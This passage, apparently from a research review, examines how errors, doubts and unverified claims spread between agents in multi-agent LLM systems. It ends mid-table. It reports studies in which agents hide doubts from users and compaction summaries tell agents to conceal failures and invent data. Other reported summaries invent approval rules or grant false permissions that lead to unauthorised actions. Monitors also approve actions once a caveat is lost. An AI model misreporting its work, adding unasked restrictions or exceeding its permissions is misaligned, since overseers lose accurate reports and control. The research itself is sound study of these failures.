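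Laban and colleagues did not test a model that made all 20 edits in one continuous session, so their results don't show whether a single agent would do less damage than a chain. In a smaller test, they found that GPT-5.4 kept 87% of the content when it repeated one kind of edit, but 67% when the edits varied. Agents in a divided system usually do different kinds of work, so the text changes form at each handoff.

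### How a false number becomes a conclusion

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed false numbers through three such handoffs. Their system answers questions about companies' finances. A Researcher agent extracts figures from official filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios from them, a Writer turns the results into prose, and a Reviewer checks that the prose is consistent. Each agent sees only the previous agent's text, so the Reviewer cannot consult the filings.

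The paper's example is Boeing's cost of goods sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the first agent's output gives $71.2 billion. The Analyst calculates from the false figure that costs rose by 8.3%. The Writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer approves the passage as sound reasoning. By then there are three false statements instead of one, and the explanation makes the number look more believable.

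To measure this, Singh and Pawar inserted 346 false numbers into the Researcher's output across 140 questions. They changed amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. GPT-4o then looked for suspicious claims at each stage, without access to the filings.

| Stage | False numbers GPT-4o detected | Reported probability of escaping a check before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher: raw figures | 72.0% | 24.6% |
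| Analyst: derived figures | 60.4% | 48.3% |
| Writer: prose | 53.2% | 89.3% |
| Reviewer: approved report | 50.9% | – |

Singh and Pawar conclude that false numbers become harder to detect as they change form. That is probably true, but their figures overstate the effect, because detection also falls when an agent drops the false number, leaving nothing to detect. The paper doesn't separate the two causes. In another run, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, only 60.7% of the false numbers remained in the final report.

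The escape probabilities have a similar problem. They come from an experiment in which a program compared the numbers with reference values at each handoff and reported any errors to the next agent. Each probability is the share of all 346 false numbers that the check did not catch, including those that agents had already removed. Only about a quarter of the false numbers remained when the Writer finished, so an escape probability of 89.3% makes the last check look far worse than it was. It caught 10.7% of the original 346, which was more than two-fifths of those still there.

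The paper also multiplies the three probabilities to predict that 10.6% of false numbers will survive. That would work if the checks caught errors independently of one another. In fact 23.1% escaped all three checks, because the later ones mostly caught numbers that the first had already caught.

The case for checking early is much stronger. The first check alone caught 75.4% of the false numbers, and all three together caught 76.9%. With these checks, the share of false numbers that survived to the final report fell from 60.7% to 16.2%. A single check at the end left 58.4%, but it had little chance to do better because no agent came after it to make corrections. In 87 of 266 interventions, however, early checking removed the false number but the correct one did not replace it, so the reader got no number at all.

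Singh and Pawar added two or three errors to each Researcher's output, however accurate it was, so their experiment can show how likely an error is to survive but not how often agents make one. It also has no single-agent control, so we can't tell how often a single agent would notice its own mistake. A single agent that misread Boeing's costs could build the same false explanation on them, but it would still have the filing in its context and might notice the error.

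### Handing over unfinished work

In all of these experiments, the facts were in the text from the start. But agents often have to hand over work before they know which facts matter. Liu (2026) studied this case in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* and, unlike Singh and Pawar, compared the chain with a single agent.

Liu built 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one game, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, and the game ends if the player takes too long. The player scores up to five marks for progress. The starting situation changes each time, so a note for the next player has to explain the rules instead of listing the winning moves.

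The rules of each game fit into 300 characters. The weakest of the six models reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts when it had a note that the game's designer wrote, and in 0.6% when it had no note.

The single agent played each game eight times and kept its whole history. In the chain, eight agents each played once and passed a note of up to 300 characters to the next. Both met the same situations in the same order. The table gives average scores for the fifth to eighth attempts, along with scores for agents that received no information and agents that received the designer's note.

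| Model | No information | Chain | Single agent | Designer's note | Share of learning lost in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash (31 games) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

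All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. The eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did after four attempts. For the two models with the slowest chains, the equivalent was two and a half to three attempts.

Liu tested two more chains to find the cause. In one, the agents still played from 300-character notes, but whoever wrote a note could read the full record of every earlier attempt. In the other, each agent received the full record and no note. Liu ran all the versions with three models, on the ten games where each model had lost the most, and compared them to split the loss into three parts.

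| Model | Total loss in marks | From summarising summaries | From fitting the record into 300 characters | From changing the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | 1.08 | 0.72 | −0.49 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | 1.82 | 0.82 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.30 |

Switching to a new agent did not clearly hurt results, and Astra's fresh agents did slightly better than the one that had played every game. For the two stronger models, Astra and Sol, most of the loss came from writing each summary from the previous summary. Writing from the full record recovered 82% of Astra's loss and 70% of Sol's, but only 40% of Terra's. A weaker model benefits less because it is also worse at summarising a full record.

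These percentages somewhat overstate the recovery. Astra's fresh agents offset part of its total loss, which makes the recovered share look larger. Choosing the ten worst games also makes any remedy look better, since some of them were probably among the worst by chance. On all 56 games, writing from the record recovered 0.39 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.64) of the 0.64 marks that Sol had lost, or 61%.

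The notes suggest why the chain falls behind. When one of Sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note also stated it correctly 89% of the time. When a note left out a rule, the next one supplied it only 14% of the time. Liu's explanation for the missing rules is that an agent often needs evidence from several attempts to work out a rule, but each writer has seen only one attempt. The writer doesn't know which details will matter, so it leaves them out, and the next agent can't compare them with details from its own attempt.

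The pattern across games fits this explanation. Sol's chain lost almost nothing (0.03 marks) on games that the single agent solved within two attempts, but it lost 1.01 marks on games that the single agent solved after its fourth attempt or never solved. A stronger model still loses marks, but on the harder games that it has only just become able to learn.

The same thing could happen in the drug report. Suppose each of the five workers reads about a different patient with an unusual rash. A single case hardly deserves a line in a one-page summary, so every worker leaves it out. Even if all five summaries are accurate, the orchestrator gets no report of the five cases.

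Liu measured progress in a game, not truthfulness, but the notes did contain falsehoods. On the ten games where Sol lost the most, false claims made up 18% of the text of its later notes and true rules made up 16%. On ten games with no loss, false claims made up 8% and true rules 44%. Harder games would produce more wrong guesses with or without handoffs, so the handoffs do not account for all of this difference.

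Better instructions hardly helped. On its ten worst games, Sol scored 1.65 with ordinary notes, 1.98 when Liu asked each writer to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when Liu asked for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. In Zeng's experiment one instruction was enough to save every fact, but those agents had all the facts in front of them, and an instruction can't make an agent write down something it hasn't worked out. Longer notes did help, probably because they have room for observations the writer can't yet explain. Sol scored 3.83 with 1,500-character notes, a little more than the 3.47 it reached with 300-character notes written from the record.

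The games are artificial and 300 characters is far less than a worker's page of findings, so the size of the loss may not carry over to research reports. The cause probably does, and it also affects single agents, because an agent that runs out of context and repeatedly compacts its history is summarising its own summaries. Since changing the agent caused so little loss in Liu's experiment, a single agent might lose about as much as a chain does.

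Liu recommends storing the full record outside the agents' working context and giving it to whichever agent writes the next summary. For the drug report, the orchestrator would read the ten documents as well as the workers' five pages. The designer had divided the task to avoid putting that much text in one agent's context.

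## How do doubts and missing checks disappear between agents?

A claim can reach the next agent intact and still mislead it. The agent that wrote the claim may have been unsure about it, or may have known that nobody had checked it. The next agent can't take that into account unless the handoff includes that information.

Suppose one trial paper for the drug report gives two counts of patients with liver damage, 4 in the text and 7 in a table. The worker decides, without much confidence, that the text is right, and writes "4 of 212 patients" on its page. The claim has a source, and no number has changed. But the orchestrator sees only the 4, so it has no reason to ask the worker to look again or to give both counts in the report.

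### A close decision looks like a confident one

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when an agent makes a decision that could easily have gone another way. The result it passes on, such as a search query, a completed form or a fluent answer, shows no sign of that uncertainty, so agents that use the result trust it more than they should.

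The cause, they argue, is that an agent can weigh several options but has to send one. In their example, two agents each choose among three search queries. One agent gives the queries probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, and the other gives them 36%, 34% and 30%. Both send the first query. Entropy measures how spread out such probabilities are:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The entropy is 0.33 bits for the first agent and 1.58 bits for the second, almost the maximum for three options. The agent that receives the query can judge whether it looks sensible, but can't tell the two cases apart because the text is identical. A single agent is better placed, because any reasons for hesitating that it wrote down are usually still in its context when it takes the next step.

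Shi and colleagues tested whether doubt can survive a handoff. They had a small model (Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters) answer each question 20 times by searching the web. They grouped the answers by meaning and labelled a question as uncertain if its answers were spread over many groups. A classifier then tried to recover this label from four kinds of handoff: the answer alone, the answer with a confidence score, the answer with a written description of the doubt, and the answer with data from the model's internal state. The classifier did best with the internal data, so they propose attaching such data to handoffs, for example as a few extra vectors in the next model's input.

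The experiment shows that the scores and descriptions it used were poor, but not that numbers and words in general can't express the doubt. The label comes from comparing a single number, the entropy of the 20 answers, with a threshold, so a handoff that included this number would have been enough to recover the label perfectly. The label also measures consistency rather than truth, so a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times counts as certain.

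The remedy also requires access to the models' internals and compatibility between the sender and the receiver, so it can't be used in many systems built on commercial models. But a simpler signal may still help. In a separate comparison, giving the later model some signal of uncertainty reduced overconfidence in every model the researchers tested.

### A claim nobody checked

Even when an agent writes down its doubt, the next agent may delete it. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested this with safety monitors, models that approve or refuse actions that other agents propose. The test used 40 actions that are acceptable only if someone has authorised them, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a company's data. Each monitor saw the same request with no claim about authorisation, with a claim marked as unverified, with the bare claim "this action is authorized", or with the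 same claim marked as verified. The table shows average approval for five of the 11 monitors.

| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

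The monitors treated a claim with no label almost exactly like one marked "verified". An agent that drops the word "unverified" when shortening a note therefore does nearly as much harm as one that adds the word "verified". Six monitors, including Mistral-7B, mostly approved the actions even when the note marked the claim as unverified, so keeping the marker would have helped little with them.

Hu then measured how often ordinary agents remove the caveat when nobody is prompting them to. Two strong models judged whether a reader could still tell that the claim was unverified. Five summarising models lost the caveat completely in 10% to 13% of 60 summaries. When models compressed notes for storage in memory, they lost it in 36% to 90% of the notes, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B kept the caveat in all 12 of its summaries but lost it in 45 of its 50 memory notes, so the loss was probably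 caused by the pressure to write a very short note rather than by an inability to identify the caveat as important.

In a chain with a summariser, a memory compressor and a monitor, monitors approved 0% to 5% of the 40 actions when the caveat was in place, and 57% to 81% at the end of the chain. The caveat was less useful than this makes it look, because it made the monitors more cautious about everything without making them better at telling good requests from bad ones. While they could see it, they also refused 47% to 100% of 16 routine requests that they should have approved, and after the chain they refused none of these.

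Monitors often approve actions even when the summary keeps the caveat. With a better summariser, the caveat's wording survived in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but approval fell only from 58% to 48% for one monitor and from 53% to 43% for another. Some summaries emphasised the authorisation and left the caveat to the end, as in "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." When Hu added a clear tag to the end of notes that had lost the caveat, approval fell by 15 to 27 percentage points but remained between 41% and 69%. Naming the source of a claim was much less effective than saying it was unverified. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of actions when the note described the claim as "requester-reported", compared with 16% when it used the word "unverified".

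Telling the monitors to accept only verified authorisation solved the problem for two models, made it worse for a third, and led Llama-3.1-8B to refuse many legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing the status of each claim in a separate field that agents can't rewrite as prose, but did not build such a system.

Most of these models are small and old, and the claims concern permission, not facts. The rates probably don't carry over to a research report, but the same thing can happen there. If a worker writes "the manufacturer reports no deaths, which no other source confirms", that could be shortened to "no deaths", which the orchestrator will probably read as an established finding.

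### When a worker's report is wrong

An orchestrator might still catch such a claim if it compared the worker's report with what it already knows. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how often that happens by asking 14 models to summarise three documents at a time from a set of 45: 15 well-known scientific papers, 15 papers published after the models' training ended, and 15 nineteenth-century novels. For each document, the model could call a sub-agent, which returned a five-sentence summary but not the document itself.

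The researchers prepared these summaries in advance. In one version, they replaced a main claim with a false one. For example, the altered summary of *Attention Is All You Need* described the Transformer as using convolution instead of attention, the mechanism the paper is famous for. The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent repeated the false claim. The override rate is the same share, counted only for documents that the model had described correctly without help in at least two of three attempts.

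| Documents | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known papers | 24.0% | 18.8% |
| Novels | 40.8% | 39.3% |
| New papers | 55.4% | 49.4% |
| All, averaged over models | 40.1% | 26.8% |

In the other cases, the agents did not always correct the false claim, since an answer that left it out or gave both the true and false versions also counted as not adopting it. When the researchers added a false claim to an otherwise correct summary instead of replacing a true one, agents repeated it 27.3% of the time.

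Prior knowledge offers some protection, since agents repeated false claims about new papers more than twice as often as those about famous ones. But people mostly commission research reports on things a model does not already know, so the rate for new papers is the most relevant. The rate was even higher in a harder test, in which seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts after reading a sub-agent's report of eight to ten sentences. When the researchers changed one decisive sentence in the report, the models chose the false answer 94.7% of the time.

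The agents had good reason to trust their workers' reports. They answered 99.2% of the questions correctly with correct reports and 40.3% with no report, so distrusting the workers would have lost most of that gain. The problem was that the agents could not check the reports. They never saw the source text, and in the main test a second request for the same document returned the same summary word for word.

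The agents were also about as likely to adopt a false summary when it didn't come from a sub-agent. For six of the models, Yang and colleagues put the same false summaries directly into the prompt, either as something the user had found out or under a heading for background material. The adoption rates were 36.7% and 37.4% respectively, compared with 39.0% when a sub-agent supplied the summaries. So a single agent would make about as many of these mistakes if it had to rely on someone else's summaries, and its advantage in the drug report is that it has the papers themselves.

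An agent that suspects a worker's report is wrong could at least warn the user. Yang and colleagues counted warnings in two related tests, in which they altered the results of agents' web searches and of calculations the agents ran as code. Agents that gave a false result as their answer warned the user in 4.2% of cases. One model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, gave most of those warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%.

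The agents often had doubts that they did not report. The table shows what two Qwen models wrote in their reasoning before giving a false calculation as their answer. The first column includes remarks about minor matters such as rounding, so the second is stronger evidence of unreported doubts.

| Model | Reasoning noted a conflict | Reasoning contained the correct number | Answer warned the user |
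|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |

An agent can therefore lose a doubt between its reasoning and its answer, even without a handoff to another agent. In a divided system this can happen twice, once when the worker writes its page and again when the orchestrator writes the report.

Instructions helped a little. Telling agents to compare each sub-agent's summary with their own knowledge cut adoption from 39.0% to 29.3%, but it also lowered accuracy when the summaries were correct, from 68.1% to 63.7%. Telling agents to seek more evidence when they noticed a conflict lowered adoption to 35.2% without reducing accuracy. Telling them to disclose conflicts had no clear effect on how often they repeated sub-agents' false claims.

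These experiments show what happens after a worker makes a mistake, not how often workers make mistakes. The researchers tested the strongest models only on web search, where GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted 49% to 59% of the false answers. Better models may make fewer mistakes as workers, but they don't seem to have become good at correcting workers' mistakes when they are orchestrators.

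### When several agents agree

An orchestrator that can't check a claim might look for a second worker that reports the same thing. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the two workers tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that half of the claims are true and that each agent judges a claim correctly 80% of the time. If two agents err independently and both accept a claim, the probability that it is true is 94%. If the second agent always reaches the same verdict as the first, the probability is only 80%, the same as with one agent. If the second agent copies the first agent's verdict half the time and judges independently otherwise, the probability is 86%. The orchestrator sees two agents in agreement in all three cases and can't tell which probability applies.

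Copies of one model are likely to share errors because they have the same training. Conversation can make this worse, as it did in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debate experiment.

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, models how a false claim spreads through a group of agents that read one another's answers. The probability that one agent adopts another's claim is

*P* = σ(β₁*c* − β₂*D* + β₃*S*)

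where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, *c* is the first agent's confidence in the claim, *D* is how much the two agents disagree, *S* is the first agent's influence in the network, and the β values are weights. Nothing in the formula depends directly on whether the claim is true. An agent that sounds confident can therefore convince a second one, whose agreement makes the claim look better supported when a third agent reads it. The equation is an assumption about how agents behave, so it describes how false consensus could arise without proving that it does.

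The experiment used six different agents, not copies of one model. They answered 1,317 general-knowledge questions over five rounds and read their neighbours' answers between rounds. Jamshidi calculated a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. False claims keep spreading when it is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. Without safeguards, the number was 1.08 overall and 1.21 in networks where a few agents had most of the connections. With safeguards that checked claims against outside evidence and reduced the influence of unreliable agents, the overall number fell to 0.81 and the hallucination rate fell from 11.8% to 7.2%.

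These headline figures compare a protected group with an unprotected one, so we can't tell from them whether a single agent would have done better than either. Much of the improvement may also come from the outside evidence, which a single agent could use too.

The agents in this study formed a replicated system, because they all worked on the same questions. Workers in a divided system usually read different documents and never see one another's pages, so they can't persuade one another of a mistake, but they can still create a false impression of agreement. Suppose a trial paper reports the 4 cases of liver damage and the regulator's review repeats that figure from the same trial. Two workers report it, each from a different document, and the orchestrator writes that two sources confirm it. A single agent could make this error too, but it has both documents in its context and a better chance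 of noticing that they describe the same patients.

### A single agent's notes to itself

A single agent also hands work to itself when compaction replaces its history with a summary. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) studied whether these summaries contain rules that nobody set.

In one case, an agent could publish release notes without approval. It asked for permission anyway, but named the wrong place to publish them, and the system rejected the request. Its summary then included an instruction for the next stage of the task to "obtain explicit approval to publish the release notes". In another case, a manager approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval. The summary included the approval but not its withdrawal.

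Such errors were uncommon. On new instances of 60 test tasks, two AI readers confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's. They confirmed a false permission in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. The true rates may be higher, because the AI readers saw only summaries that a simple program had flagged, and two human readers who checked a sample found more errors than the AI readers did. Two much larger models had similar rates of invented restrictions, 1.3% and 1.7%.

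These percentages are much lower than the 36% to 90% of memory notes that lost a caveat in Hu's test, but the two figures count different things. Each of Hu's notes started with a caveat that the model could lose, whereas Chu counted rules that agents added to any summary. The difference doesn't show that a single agent's summaries are safer than a team's. Hu's memory compressors do much the same job as compaction, and a single agent that used one would presumably lose caveats as often.

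Many of the invented restrictions began as guesses. Chu traced 64 of these restrictions from an earlier set of tasks. In 46 cases, the agent's reasoning had already linked the action with approval, often tentatively, as in "Before publishing, I might need approval". In the summary, the guess became a requirement, which is confidence laundering with only one agent.

The guesses may have come from a vague sentence in the agents' instructions, "Some actions need approval." Chu told the agents instead that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. Invented restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% of summaries on the earlier tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on the test tasks. Agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before. The new instruction works only if the rules or the request name every action that needs approval.

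During training, some OpenAI models wrote compaction summaries that contained instructions to hide failures and invent missing data, according to a notice OpenAI updated in September 2026, which Chu cites. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and reported that better grading lowered the rate in later training runs.

To test whether the false sentences changed what agents did next, Chu restored each task to the moment of compaction and reran the rest under three conditions. The agent continued from its original summary, from the same summary with the false sentences replaced by neutral filler, or from its full history without compaction. The table covers only summaries that contained a confirmed error.

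| What the agent continued from | Asked for confirmation, first test | Asked for confirmation, follow-up | Took an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | 126 of 148 runs | 121 of 156 | 24 of 120 |
| Summary without the false sentences | 119 of 148 | 106 of 156 | 7 of 120 |
| Full history | 51 of 148 | 55 of 156 | 0 of 120 |

False permissions seem to have caused real harm, since most of the unauthorised actions disappeared when Chu removed the sentences stating those permissions. However, Chu pooled two small sets for this result after seeing the data, and a later set showed a weaker effect, with unauthorised actions falling from 17 of 48 runs to 11. Removing invented restrictions made little difference. The change in the first test could easily have been chance, and the one in the follow-up depended on a few tasks. Removal probably did little because the summary also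 lacked a fact the agent needed, such as the correct place to publish. When Chu wrote the true permission into the summary, including the permitted place, requests for confirmation in the first test fell to 43 of 148.

The last row comes closest to comparing a handoff with a continuous context. With the same model and task, the agent that kept its history made far fewer of these errors than the agent whose history was compacted. The gap is probably larger than it would be in most products, because the compacted agent could not see the user's original request and Chu selected summaries that were already wrong. The result still suggests that a single agent loses much of its advantage once it has to compact. But a single agent compacts only when its context fills up, while dividing the drug report involves ten handoffs even if all ten documents would have fitted into one context.

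## Which agent introduces the unsupported claims in a research report?

Singh and Pawar planted false numbers to see how far they would spread, but working research systems also produce unsupported claims on their own. Hirsch and colleagues used citations to trace where these claims came from in three open-source systems. Agents that summarised a single web page made few mistakes, while agents that combined several sources made many. Most of the faults that reached readers arose near the end, when an agent wrote the report. In the two systems with stronger models, most of these faults were missing or incomplete citations rather than invented content.

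### How a citation passes through the system

A deep research system searches the web and writes a cited report. Its searchers pass on either summaries of pages or snippets copied word for word. Researchers, the system's workers, turn these into notes for the orchestrator.

The agents have to preserve the citations through all of these steps. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a common method. The agents that read the documents put a bracketed identifier beside each snippet, the next agent keeps the identifiers when it merges snippets, and the system adds a list of sources to the report. If every agent copies the identifiers correctly, readers can trace each sentence to a web page. But an agent that merges two snippets and keeps only one identifier leaves part of its sentence without a source, even if the whole sentence is true. *VeriTrace* (2026) guards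 against a related mistake by showing the agent that writes a section only the evidence for that section, so it can't cite a source meant for another.

### Testing each agent against what it received

Hirsch and colleagues logged everything each agent received and wrote. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, then checked individual sentences against the inputs of the agent that wrote them. The test treats those inputs as correct, so a sentence passes if it accurately repeats a claim that another agent made up.

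One sentence in a report by AI-Q, a system from the chip maker Nvidia, concerns the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. It states that in 1992 the company expected to keep most of its major holdings, whatever their price relative to their intrinsic value. The judge tests such a sentence in five steps:

1. It copies out every passage in the orchestrator's inputs that supports the sentence. If these passages don't fully support it, the sentence is a **hallucination**. Here a researcher's note makes the same claim, so the sentence passes.
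2. It finds the citations for each passage. The note cites Berkshire's 1992 letter to shareholders.
3. It sets aside any passages without citations and checks whether the rest still support the sentence. If they don't, the error is **reliance on uncited input**. The note has a citation, so the sentence passes again.
4. It looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is **uncited output**. The test stops here, because the orchestrator left out the link to the letter.
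5. If the sentence had citations, the judge would keep only the passages whose sources the sentence also cites. If those passages didn't support it, the error would be **insufficient citations**.

The sentence about Berkshire therefore counts as an error even though it reports the letter accurately. A correct claim can also have insufficient citations. A researcher wrote that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI, about 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited only a press release. The release gives the investment but not the percentage, which came from other documents the researcher had read.

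Even a claim labeled a hallucination may be true. The judge gave that label to a sentence about Japanese consumers' willingness to pay for safer food because the orchestrator's inputs did not support two parts of it. The study the sentence cites discusses some of those points, so they may have come from the model's training data.

To find where errors in the final report began, Hirsch and colleagues started with sentences that their cited pages did not support. For each one, they checked whether the text the orchestrator had received supported it. If it did, they followed the supporting passages to the agent that had written them and repeated the check there, until they found a claim that the agent's own sources did not support or reached a web page.

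In one case, a searcher introduced the unsupported claims. It wrote in its summary that a new US Space Force office would share tracking data with NASA and allied countries and add the data to joint databases, but none of the pages it retrieved mentioned either commitment. A researcher repeated the claim about databases and attached links from the search, and the orchestrator accurately summarised the researcher's note. Readers saw the claim with links to three real articles that did not support it.

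### Combining sources goes wrong more often than summarising one

Besides AI-Q, the study covers MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 requests and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each request. They counted the searchers as agents, although some are only single calls to a model or a search service.

| System | Agent and its output | Model | Mistakes | Hallucinations as a share of mistakes |
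|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher, snippets from one page | Search service | 3.8% | – |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summaries of several pages | Search service | 62.0% | – |
| AI-Q | Researcher, notes | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% | 79% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator, report | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, snippets from one page | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% | – |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% | – |
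| MS-Agent | Researcher, notes | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% | 92% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter, draft chapters | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% | 78% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator, edited report | GPT-5 | 16.8% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summaries of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% | Most |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher, notes | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | Most |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator, report | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | Most |

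Between 0.9% and 14.9% of snippets and summaries drawn from a single page had mistakes, compared with 62.0% of AI-Q's summaries of several pages. That comparison alone proves little, because an outside search service wrote the AI-Q summaries and may have used a worse model.

Comparisons within the other two systems are more convincing. MS-Agent's searcher made the fewest mistakes despite using the system's smallest model, so its task was probably easier. TrajectoryKit used the same model throughout, and its mistake rate rose from 14.9% for summaries of single pages to 92.5% for the final report. A summary of one page can hardly cite the wrong page, but citation faults can't account for the increase because most of TrajectoryKit's mistakes were hallucinations.

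A single agent that writes a report from ten documents also has to combine them and could make the same mistakes, so these rates aren't evidence against dividing the task.

The type of mistake seems to depend on the model. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, weaker models write the notes and mostly hallucinate, while stronger models write the final report and mostly make citation errors. TrajectoryKit's weak model hallucinates in every role. Hirsch and colleagues consider model ability a plausible explanation for this pattern, but nobody has tested it by running the same system with the models swapped.

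The judge is not very accurate either. When people classified 50 sentences from AI-Q, the judge's labels matched theirs exactly for 76% of the sentences. That much error should not explain large differences, such as 0.9% against 61.6%, but it may explain small ones.

### Which errors reach the reader

| System | Citation recall of the final report | Errors that began at the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations | Estimated share of claims with a hallucination |
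|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% | 88% |

The last column is a rough estimate that assumes one error per failed claim. It multiplies the share of claims that failed the citation test by the share of errors that were hallucinations. For AI-Q, this is 41.3% × 31%, or about 13% of all claims. Another 28% of all claims failed with only citation faults.

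Citation recall is a poor guide to how much of a report is false. MS-Agent's recall is less than half of AI-Q's, yet a smaller share of its claims seem to be hallucinations. Its recall is low partly because its reports sometimes cite an agent's internal notes, which readers can't open.

However, the tracing method probably misses some hallucinations, because it starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first fault it finds. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method records only the orchestrator's citation fault. This could happen often, because about 56% of the sampled sentences in AI-Q's notes were hallucinations (79% of 70.8%). MS-Agent's figure is even more doubtful, because about 48% of the sentences written by the reporter, which drafts its chapters, were hallucinations.

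For the same reason, the 84.7% for AI-Q's orchestrator doesn't mean that its researchers were harmless, even though their notes account for only 14.8% of the errors in the final report. The orchestrator may have left out many of their invented claims, and it may also have added a citation fault to some of the ones it used.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, also found that late steps are prone to error. They studied 2,790 runs of two agent systems on questions with short answers, using labels that models proposed and human experts checked. Searching was common and had a relatively low error rate, while choosing an answer and writing it up had much higher rates. Of the successful runs, 36.9% still contained an error. Unlike Hirsch and colleagues, they also count a step as an error if it relies on an earlier mistake, which raises the rates for late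 steps.

Neither study measures omissions. *DRBench Pro* (2026) offers a way to do so by comparing the knowledge in the material a system retrieved with the knowledge in its report. This separates findings the system never retrieved from those it retrieved but left out.

### Two small changes to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues used their results to choose two changes, which they tested separately on 50 requests. The first added an instruction to the orchestrator's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." The second replaced the researchers' notes with raw snippets from the pages the notes cited. The researchers still chose the sources, but the orchestrator read their original text.

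| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| With the instruction | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |
| With raw snippets | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |

Citation precision measures the share of citations that are relevant to the sentences they accompany. The figures after ± are standard errors. Both changes raised recall by about 5 points, but if the runs were independent, each gain would be only about one standard error of the difference, which chance could easily produce. All versions answered the same requests, so comparing them request by request might give a clearer answer, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The strongest result is the 6.5-point gain in precision from raw snippets, at 1.8 standard errors.

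The instruction did change how the orchestrator cited its sources. Sentences without any citation fell from 48% to 13% of its errors. But all citation faults fell only from 70% to 60%, so other citation faults made up a larger share than before. The orchestrator may have started citing sources for claims it would previously have left uncited, without always citing enough.

There is a stronger case for using raw snippets, because they are not rewritten by the agent with the highest mistake rate in the system. Liu's chains also improved when whoever wrote a note could read the full record. Snippets can mislead by leaving out context, but only 3.8% of the AI-Q snippets that Hirsch and colleagues checked did so.

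Adding a checking agent is another option. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) found that citation validity and factual correctness both fell substantially when its system ran without the checker. The checker had also prompted the system to search more, which may explain part of its benefit. Without it, the system finished only 68 of 100 reports, so the comparison covers only those 68.

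### Do single agents cite their sources better?

Hirsch and colleagues did not test an agent working alone, so their study shows where errors occur, but not whether dividing the task caused them. Several other studies from 2026 compare single agents with systems that divide the task among several agents, but few measure citations.

In *ScaffoldAgent*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran several research systems with the same two models. Citation accuracy is the share of cited statements that the cited page supports.

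| System | Arrangement | Accuracy with Qwen3-32B | Accuracy with DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Single agent | 23.8% | 17.8% |
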